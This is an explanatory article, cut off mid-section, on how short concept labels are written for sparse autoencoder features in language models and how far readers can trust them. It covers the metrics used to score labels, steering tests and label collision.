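# What people can infer from short concept labels for a model's internal features

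## How a model's internal state becomes a short list of labels

Concept labels are words or short phrases, such as "plural nouns" or "legal citations", that researchers attach to parts of an AI model's internal state to describe what those parts stand for. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's output by the computation inside it. A language model produces thousands of numbers for every word it processes, and nobody can read those numbers directly. Researchers therefore break them into components called features, label each feature, and show a person the labels of the few most active ones. The person might conclude from this list that the model has registered a legal document, or that it is about to write a woman's name. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on several steps between the text and the screen, almost none of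 which are visible in the list.

### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which recomputes the numbers using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and it is the "internal state" that a list of labels usually describes.

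Some of these numbers are the outputs of single neurons, but labeling individual neurons works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a neuron, which researchers call polysemantic.

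The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works because most properties are absent from most text, so the combinations rarely interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues add that a neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both.

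### From a vector to features

The most common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few features. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, the same for every input. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length one in the same space as $\mathbf{x}$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, a number that is zero when the feature is inactive and positive otherwise. The SAE computes it as

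$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, $\mathbf{b}_e$ is another offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

Training adjusts all of these to keep two quantities small: the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction, and a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. The second quantity penalizes active features, so training favors accurate reconstructions that use few of them. The dictionary of available features is still large. Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 features for a block of 512 neurons. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features, with usually under 1% active on a given input.

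Training gives feature 347 a direction and a rule for computing a number, but no label. A person or another model has to supply the label afterwards, and as Kim and colleagues stress, no answer key gives the feature's true meaning.

### Where the words come from

The oldest automated labels come from work on image models and are chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compared the image regions that activated a neuron with regions that people had marked by concept, and accepted a concept when the overlap passed a threshold. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for marked regions. It first uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to score every image in a collection against every entry in a vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then records how strongly the neuron responds to each image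 and picks the word whose scores across the images best match those responses, even if no word in the vocabulary fits well.

A label can also consist of tokens. These may be the tokens on which the feature is active, or the tokens that it promotes, meaning those whose logits go up when the feature is active. Researchers calculate the promoted tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. The two sets can look nothing alike. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI described a feature that was active on function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern. The language model that had to explain it was at a loss until it saw the promoted tokens: "her", "she", "herself", "hers". (The Jacobian lens also yields a ranked list of words, but it reads them from the activation vector without any dictionary of features.)

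Most labels in use today are phrases that a language model writes after looking at examples. The practice dates from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain single neurons. OpenAI released explanations for every neuron in the older model GPT-2, and called them imperfect. Later that year Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to SAE features, with Claude 2 as the writer. For each feature, Claude saw 49 snippets: ten from the top of the feature's activation range, two from each of twelve other bands, five chosen at random, and ten in which the top-activating tokens appeared in different contexts. It also saw the tokens that the feature promoted and suppressed most.

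The writers have changed since then and the recipe much less. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a version that others now follow:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large body of text (they used ten million tokens) and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose some of those places. Paulo and colleagues took 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens in each, and noted the strength of the activation.
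3. Show the snippets to a language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they share.
4. Give the description to a language model that has to tell activating from non-activating snippets with its help, and score the description by the result.
5. Store the description under the feature's number.

One of their features was active in snippets such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. Someone might shorten this description to "returning" to fit a crowded display.

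When a label appears beside a new text, the software has looked up a phrase that a language model wrote earlier from other passages. No one has examined what the feature is doing in the new text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) state that the set of labels is fixed once for each SAE. They describe writing a label from ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, which show what the label should exclude.

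Many researchers take their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the site's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but it also offers better ones by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other researchers produce their own labels. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 names each feature from the 15 responses that activate it most. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also builds its labels from top-activating examples and uses Neuronpedia only as a cross-check. It describes the labels as "brief interpretability anchors" and states that they are not definitive names. A newer line of work, which includes *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), generates the explanation from the feature's direction in the model.

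Once the labels are stored, making the list is quick. *Pando* (2026) tests whether interpretability methods help when models do not explain themselves, and it includes a simple method for making the list. The method finds the features most strongly active on the last input token, across all layers, and prints each one's activation next to its Neuronpedia description, with no further filtering.

### Four features on the word "growing"

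In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026), a philosopher of language, examines whether features could be the parts that make up word meanings. He used the public display for *Towards Monosemanticity* to look at a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". On the token "growing", only four features had activations that did not round to zero at two decimal places, a list short enough to check by hand. Each feature has a short label written by a person and a longer one written by Claude. The percentages are listed under "% of Max", which presumably means a share of the highest activation recorded for that feature.

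| Feature | % of Max | Human label | Claude's label, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 45.44 | "grow"/"grown" | "grow" and its inflections, most strongly for literal increase in size or quantity |
| 3962 | 15.02 | Words predicting me/myself/I ? | First-person pronouns, actions, adverbs about the passage of time |
| 3139 | 12.43 | Word endings with "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing", more strongly for common verbs |
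| 3663 | 8.29 | Physical/human-body-related verbs | Physical actions and states involving force or effort |

A reader who has the human labels but not the sentence can correctly infer "growing" from "grow" and "-ing", and a first-person speaker from "me/myself/I". But with the addition of a label for a verb to do with the body, the reader would naturally guess that the speaker is talking about getting taller or heavier, when Melville's narrator is talking about his mood.

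Four labels are not enough to tell whether this reader has misjudged the model. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "growing" it has not yet reached "grim". The text so far could continue with "growing taller" as well as "growing grim", so the model's state could reasonably lean towards bodily growth. In that case, the reader would be wrong about the sentence but roughly right about the state. According to Claude's longer label for feature 347, the feature activates more strongly for literal growth. Its activation here is less than half its maximum, which hints at a less literal meaning, but a reader who sees only the short label "grow" would miss that hint.

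Grindrod finds two of the labels inexact. For feature 3962, he thinks Claude caught a subtlety that the human label misses, that the feature is active on first-person verbs to do with the passage of time. This is not obviously right, because Claude's full text groups "wanted", "kickstart", "my" and "period" together as first-person pronouns and actions, which is a poor description of "period". Claude also reports that the feature fires more or less at random at low activations, and 15% of the maximum is low. The human annotator included a question mark, and that uncertainty may be more accurate than the wording of either label.

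For feature 3663, Grindrod checked the top-activating examples and found "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". The feature seems to activate mainly on verbs that take a body part as an argument, so Claude's "force or effort" is off and the human label is closer. Even the corrected description does not fully explain the activation on "growing". In the examples, the body part comes before the verb, but in Melville's sentence the mouth comes after "growing", so the model has not yet processed it when the feature activates.

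Claude's labels are probably long because some of them include its reasoning as well as its answer. Bricken and colleagues report that for 13% of features, Claude did not mark off its final answer, so its whole chain of reasoning went into the catalogue as the label. Two of the four labels here contain a long discussion of the evidence before a closing "So in summary".

Grindrod says he cherry-picked the example because so few features were active. He notes that most tokens activate more features, including some that are hard to connect with the word's meaning. The model also has only one layer. His table is evidence about four labels and one list. The only person who interpreted it was an expert who had the sentence and the activation records in front of him, so it is not an experiment on readers.

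### What the inference rests on

To get from a list of labels to the state of the model, a reader relies on four conditions:

1. Each label is true of its feature.
2. Each label narrows down which feature it belongs to.
3. The features on the list represent what matters in the state.
4. The reader takes the words as their author intended them.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two reasons a label may describe its feature wrongly. The writer may miss a spelling pattern or topic that the texts share, or the feature may be active on such a jumble of text that no description could be true. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats advice from earlier work to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what a feature stands for.

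A true label may not identify which feature it describes. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred features that respond mainly to the token "the", each in a different kind of context. The label "the" is true of all of them, so a reader could not tell from it whether the model was processing a proof or a recipe.

Whether the list represents the state depends first on how much it leaves out. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues labelled have up to 60 features active at once, so a list of five or ten omits most of them. The SAE in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* has only 32 features and about five active per response, so a list of five can be complete, but the dictionary is very coarse. The features also don't capture all of the state. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the output of their block of neurons with the SAE's reconstruction, they kept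 79% of the block's contribution to the model's predictions, though they warn against relying on that figure. Labels can also be missing, and the gaps may not be random. Jiang and colleagues found 61,521 descriptions for an SAE with 65,536 features, and suspect that Goodfire, the company that made it, had removed many features related to harmful content.

The condition on the reader can fail even when all the other conditions are met. The label "Words predicting me/myself/I" describes what comes next in the text, but someone who skims it as "me, myself, I" will think it describes what the text already contains. EleutherAI's feature could lead to a worse version of this mistake. Its natural short label is "she, her", so a reader would assume that the model had just read about a woman. The feature activates on function words and punctuation, and makes those pronouns more likely to follow.

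## What a label claims, and how often the claim holds

People have to decide what a label claims before they can check whether it is true of its feature. The label "legal text" could mean that the feature is active on all legal text, that it is active only on legal text, or that it causes the model to write legal language, such as "hereinafter" and "the defendant".

Each of these claims can hold without the others. A feature that is active only on patent claims is active only on legal text, but it is inactive on most of it. A feature that is active on all formal writing is active on all legal text, but also on much other writing. And a feature can be active on all legal text and nothing else without affecting the model's output.

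The wording of a label can also leave unclear which texts it describes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examines the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2. One label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to", which are also ambiguous. For example, "pizza and related food items" might include all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Anyone who scores a label first has to decide which texts it describes, and that decision affects the score.

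The studies that test these claims examine one label or one feature at a time. In some, human raters judge only whether a text or an image fits a description or a set of examples. The raters are never shown a list of labels and asked what the model is doing, so the results are evidence about individual labels and features, and only indirectly about lists of labels or the people who read them.

### An invented feature for "legal text"

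In a made-up example, a researcher runs 10,000 passages through a model, counts the passages on which one feature is active, and labels the feature "legal text".

| | Legal text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Feature inactive | 360 | 9,590 | 9,950 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of activating passages that the label describes. Precision is the share of described passages that activate the feature.

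$$\text{recall} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\% \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{40}{400} = 10\%$$

If we treat the label as a prediction of where the feature will be active, precision tests the claim that the feature is active on all legal text, and recall tests the claim that it is active on nothing else. This label does well on recall and badly on precision. Some researchers instead treat the feature as a detector of legal text, which swaps the two terms, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

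Several measures combine both kinds of error in one number. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the passages that are both legal and activating by the passages that are either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{40}{50 + 400 - 40} = 9.8\%$$

Correlation also takes account of how strongly the feature is active. If $a_i$ is the feature's activation on passage $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the label describes the passage and 0 when it does not, then

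$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all $n$ passages. A perfect label would reach 1 and an unrelated one about 0. If we count the invented feature simply as on or off, its correlation with legal text is 0.27.

If a reader who cannot see the passage finds "legal text" among the active features and concludes that the passage is legal, they will be right 80% of the time, compared with 4% for a passage picked at random. The reader learns almost nothing when the label is missing. If they conclude that the passage is not legal, they will be right 96.4% of the time, but they would have been right 96% of the time with no list at all. It would also be a mistake to call this feature the model's representation of legal text, because the model processes nine out of ten legal passages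 without it.

### What raters miss when they see only the top examples

A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that activate the feature most and ask whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proves that the resulting score is recall. In the invented case, raters would see only passages from the top row of the table. They would never see the 360 legal passages that leave the feature inactive, so they would give the same score whether there were 0 such passages or 3,600.

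This makes the check easy to pass with a vague label. "Text" describes all 50 activating passages, so its recall is 100%, higher than that of "legal text". The check is even weaker in practice, because raters see the strongest activations rather than a fair sample. If the ten passages of other text are the ten weakest, "legal text" also gets a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. They imagine six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, since three of the six animals are not pets. "Dog" leaves out the cat, so its recall is 0.67, though its precision is perfect. Only "pet" scores 1 on both, and it also has the highest IoU.

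They turn this into two sanity checks for any scoring method. They start from the best available label for a neuron and a record of which inputs it describes. In the missing labels test, they delete half of those inputs from the record at random, as if the label had become too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random inputs until the record is twice as long, as if the label had become too broad. The score should fall both times. They ran the checks on eight sets of neurons and similar units from vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001:

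| Scoring method | Score falls when label is too narrow | Score falls when label is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

A method passed if the score dropped in over 90% of cases, both on these real neurons and on simulated ideal ones. Five of the 18 methods passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because features are rarely active. For example, the invented label has an accuracy of 96.3%, but nearly all of its correct predictions are for other text on which the feature is inactive. A label that described nothing would have an accuracy of 99.5%.

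The last row of the table matters most for language models, because OpenAI and Bricken's team both scored their labels this way, computing a correlation on a sample that mixed top-activating inputs with random ones. Huang and colleagues explain why this conceals labels that are too broad. OpenAI's score used ten text excerpts, five with top activations and five random. In the invented case, about 83% of the time the five random excerpts would include none of the 360 legal passages that reveal the label is too broad, and the label would look almost perfect. Any method that compares activating examples with a few random ones has this weakness, whether a person or a language model makes the comparison.

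A scoring method can pass both checks and still be bad, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, so they also tested the methods on neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. A label's high published score may therefore come from a test that is bad at telling right labels from wrong ones.

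### Raters who see more than the top examples

Having people judge all the inputs would fix this, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that it would cost about $600 per label with three raters per image. A random sample is cheaper but may contain no examples of a rare concept.

To solve this, they choose the images unevenly and correct for it afterwards. Raters are more likely to see an image if it strongly activates the neuron and if SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, assigns a high probability to the concept being present. The calculation then gives each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. This method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about one-thirtieth as many images.

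Rater error is the other difficulty. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered wrongly about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". When a concept is rare, wrong marks can then outnumber correct ones. If the workers judged the 10,000 invented passages with this error rate, they would correctly mark 348 as legal and wrongly mark another 1,248. To account for this, the study combines the ratings with SigLIP's own estimate, using Bayes' rule.

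With these savings, the study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. That made 1,000 pairs of neuron and label, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image, for $720 in total. The average correlations were low:

- 0.19 for Linear Explanations, which fits concepts from a fixed vocabulary to the neuron's whole range of activations
- 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect
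- 0.12 for each of the other three, including both methods in which a large language model writes the label

The invented "legal text" label's 10% precision is higher than all of these averages. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language models did badly because they received only the highest activations and wrote labels too specific to cover the weaker ones.

These numbers probably make labels look worse than they are in a typical list. The study tested neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and the researchers expect language models to do better on SAE features. The scores also depend on how far one trusts SigLIP's estimates. For the second classifier, the best method scores 0.24 with them and 0.15 without them. The study gives firmer evidence that elaborate labels from a language model can fit a neuron's full behavior no better than single words from a list.

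### Error rates for labels in language models

Huang and colleagues ran the earliest careful test of language model labels, which is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns single neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had an OpenAI score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection.

To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on it. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label described them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this top group, labels with higher OpenAI scores did not get better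 results (the correlation was −0.1).

The study tested the labels on words that a language model listed as fitting them. A language model tends to list typical words, but natural text also contains plenty of untypical ones, so the precision of 0.64 could well be lower on ordinary documents.

Later work, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), gives each label four scores to separate the ways it can go wrong. Clarity is high if a language model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. Responsiveness is high if natural texts that express the concept activate the feature more than texts that don't. Purity is high if strong activations occur only on the concept. This is close to the recall described above, although *FADE* computes it from "precision" because it treats the feature as the detector. Faithfulness measures the effect of steering the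 feature.

One example is a feature labeled "belt" that activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years of experience under one's belt. Every text that activates the feature contains the word "belt", so purity is high, and a rater looking at the top examples would approve the label. But a language model that writes sentences from the label will write about leather and buckles, which do not activate the feature, so clarity is low. A reader who sees "belt" in a list of labels would correctly expect the word but misunderstand its meaning. Another feature activates on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words, so a reader could not even infer which word activated it.

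Puri and colleagues also looked at published labels for Llama 3.1 8B that had been scored in the usual way, by having a model predict activations from the label. The top 10% by that score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This agrees, on a newer model, with Huang's finding that the labels with the best scores are not reliably the most accurate.

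### Features that are inactive on texts they should match

A label can have low precision because of its wording or because of the feature. The wording may be too broad, such as "legal text" for a feature that responds only to patents. Or the feature may respond to some patents but not to others that look the same, in which case no wording would help.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolate the second problem by leaving labels out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Although "sensitivity" often means recall in statistics, here it corresponds to the precision a label would have if it described only texts like the examples.

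The main test covered an SAE with about a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, and average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs of this size. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the features that look easiest to label are inactive on at least half of the texts that should activate them.

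The result would mean little if the new texts were bad imitations, so annotators who did not know where each text came from compared 102 texts with the original examples. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. People evidently could not see why some texts activated the feature and others did not.

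One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it may learn to use only the algebra feature on algebra texts, because this keeps fewer features active. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on those texts, an exception its label does not indicate. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and this held for all seven types of SAE they tested. Larger SAEs allow more specific labels, but a feature's inactivity becomes less reliable evidence that the labelled concept is absent.

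These averages come from a favorable selection of features. The study excluded features that were too rare or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. In early trials, adding automated labels to GPT-4.1-mini's instructions made the resulting texts less likely to activate the features. The researchers attributed this to the labels being too general. This is a small piece of evidence that a label can make even a dependable feature seem to cover more than it does.

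### The same meaning in another language or script

A label such as "diseases and conditions" does not mention language, so a reader will assume that the feature is active on text about diseases in any language the model knows. Karne (2026) tested this assumption in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using Gemma 3 27B and labels from Neuronpedia.

The test relies on a peculiarity of Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A simple rule converts one into the other, so the same sentence can appear in two scripts with exactly the same words. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, together with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described a topic and not a matter of form. He then counted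 how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The feature labeled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a speech by Hu, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. At layer 53, Cyrillic Serbian produced 1.35 times as many misses as Latin Serbian. The two Serbian versions differ only in their letters, so meaning cannot explain the gap. Karne thinks features work best on the forms the model saw most in training. The order of the results fits this explanation, since English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian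 under 0.3%.

The comparison between languages is less reliable than the comparison between scripts. Karne chose the features because they were active on English and Russian, so they were bound to do better in those languages, and he notes that the size of the gap to Serbian is an upper bound. He also recorded only the features active at the last token of each sentence. A feature for political leaders might have been active on the leader's name but inactive by the full stop, which would count as a miss even though the label was accurate. Neither problem obviously affects the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since he treated them alike.

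Karne compared a sample of the labels with their features' top-activating examples and found them mostly accurate. His results were nearly the same with labels from two different language models, and when he repeated the analysis with the features he had originally left out. The gaps are therefore in the features, and the labels don't show them. This makes a missing label even weaker evidence when the text is in a less common language. For example, if a feature labeled "violent content" is inactive on a Serbian text, a reader learns less than they would from the same result in English.

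### Whether the feature does what its label suggests

These measurements don't show whether a feature influences the output. Researchers usually write a label from the texts that activate a feature, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that this evidence is independent of the feature's effect on the model's behavior. The paper counts a feature as representing a concept only if the feature is active on instances of the concept and changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output.

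Researchers usually test the second part by steering. Anthropic's researchers set a feature labeled "transit infrastructure" in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store. Its answer changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Such demonstrations are persuasive, but each shows only that the label predicted the effect of one feature at one strength on one prompt.

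Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels causally and found almost no evidence that the labeled neurons have the effects their labels imply. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They then changed many neurons at once, choosing those with the best-scoring labels for a concept such as numbers or verbs. On most tasks this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely followed the concept worked far better, so the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

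SAE features are better suited to steering than single neurons, but the results are still uneven. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 to repeat Anthropic's main experiments. Basic steering worked, but its success depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

Scoring methods can hide this unevenness. The faithfulness score of Puri and colleagues is

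$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R$ lists the shares at various steering strengths. Suppose that 10% of outputs are legal with the feature at zero, and that the most effective strength raises this to 55%. Faithfulness is then 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. Because the formula takes the highest share, a feature gets the same score whether it works at every strength or only at one.

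Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that testing a feature at one steering strength is not enough to confirm its label. They studied a feature of the small model Qwen3 1.7B that they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions like "Are you sentient?" while adding the feature's direction to the model's activation vectors at different strengths. For scale, the vectors had an average length of about 1,577.

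| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

In the left half of the table, lowering the feature reduces disclaimers, which fits the label. The right half doesn't fit, because raising a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer, but the model began to say things like "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". The researchers conclude that the label describes when the feature is normally active, not what it does.

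This conclusion is plausible, but the example is weaker evidence for it than the table suggests. At a steering strength of +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the supposed new voice is repetition, and the result does not meet the criterion for a change of voice that the researchers set in advance.

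The researchers' clearest example is a feature of Gemma 2 2B whose label also mentions self-disclaimers. When they lowered the feature, using a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as one would expect from the label. The text remained fluent, but the share of answers written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which nobody could have guessed from the label. The label is therefore incomplete about the feature's effects, which is a milder fault than being wrong about them. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features for further examples and found none, though they attribute this to the text breaking down before a new voice could appear.

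Two of their other experiments are at least as important for anyone who uses steering to check a label. In one, they added random directions that disturbed the activation vectors as much as the feature directions did. These also made the model change the subject, sometimes to the origin of the universe or the philosophy of mathematics. A researcher steering a feature labeled "wonder/cosmos" might have taken a shift to the origin of the universe as confirmation of the label. Without a comparison to random directions, a change in the output that fits the label is only weak evidence for it.

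In the other experiment, the researchers lowered three features together: the disclaimer feature, "wonder/cosmos" and "philosophy-of-mind". Lowering any one of them at the same strength left recipes and car repair instructions intact. Lowering all three produced recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients, and 7 of 72 answers contained such codes. They also lowered five other sets of three features in the same way, and none of those 360 answers contained the codes, although the text often got worse in other ways. The numbers are small, but someone who read only the three labels would not expect these features to affect recipes.

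### Labels written from a feature's effects

One reply is that researchers have been labeling features from the wrong evidence. If readers want to know what a feature does, its label should be based on its effects on the output. The simplest way to find those effects is to list the tokens the feature promotes. Another is to steer the model with the feature and describe how the text changes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite two studies that support this view. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote labels based on features' effects on the output, and found that labels based on inputs did not capture those effects. Arad and colleagues scored features separately on how well they track a concept in the input and how well they produce it in the output, and found that few features do both. If that is generally true, it is a serious problem for anyone who uses a single label to describe both what a feature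 responds to and how it affects the output.

Labels based on effects can also describe features that otherwise look meaningless, such as EleutherAI's feature that is active on function words and promotes "she" and "her". Paulo and colleagues found that scoring features by their effects identifies some that seem uninterpretable from their inputs.

Such labels leave out the connection to the text the model has just read. The evidence for them often comes from steering features well beyond the activations that occur in normal text. A feature that changes the subject when steered to five times its maximum activation may do very little at the level shown in a list. The steering results for Qwen and Gemma suggest that the kind of effect can also vary with steering strength. Listing the tokens a feature promotes avoids artificial activations, but it counts only the feature's direct contribution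 to the final scores, not its effects through later layers.

Labels about outputs are also harder to check. Recall and precision compare a label with the inputs that activate a feature, so they do not apply here. Oikarinen and colleagues leave rigorous evaluation of these labels to future work.

A label could state both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, for example "active on function words, promotes female pronouns". This would remove the ambiguity, but longer labels are harder to fit in a crowded display. Even when the labeler has both kinds of evidence, as Claude did when it labeled features for Bricken's team, a shortened label may describe only one of the two, and the reader can't tell which.

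## How far a label singles out one feature

Even a true label may fit several features. Suppose a model has one feature that is active on patents and another on employment contracts, and both are labeled "legal text". This is a label collision, and someone who sees only the label may not suspect there are two features.

Collision is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both. Features 1, 2 and 4 are all active on tigers, and feature 4 is also active on cars. If all three carry the label "tiger", their labels collide, and feature 4's label also omits cars. Polysemantic features also occur in real models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes two features that were each the closest match for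 five different concepts.

The two problems need different remedies. More examples of feature 4 would reveal the cars, but they would not help anyone tell feature 1 from feature 2. *SAGE* (2025) presents a method that tests and refines several explanations for a feature, which suits polysemantic features. But the method works on one feature at a time, so an explanation can pass every test and still fit other features equally well.

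### Measuring what a label leaves open

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measures collision with information theory. Let $F$ be a feature picked at random and $A$ its label. The entropy $H(F)$ is the uncertainty about which feature it is before anyone reads the label, and $H(F \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information that the label carries about the feature's identity:

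$$I(F;A) = H(F) - H(F \mid A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates.

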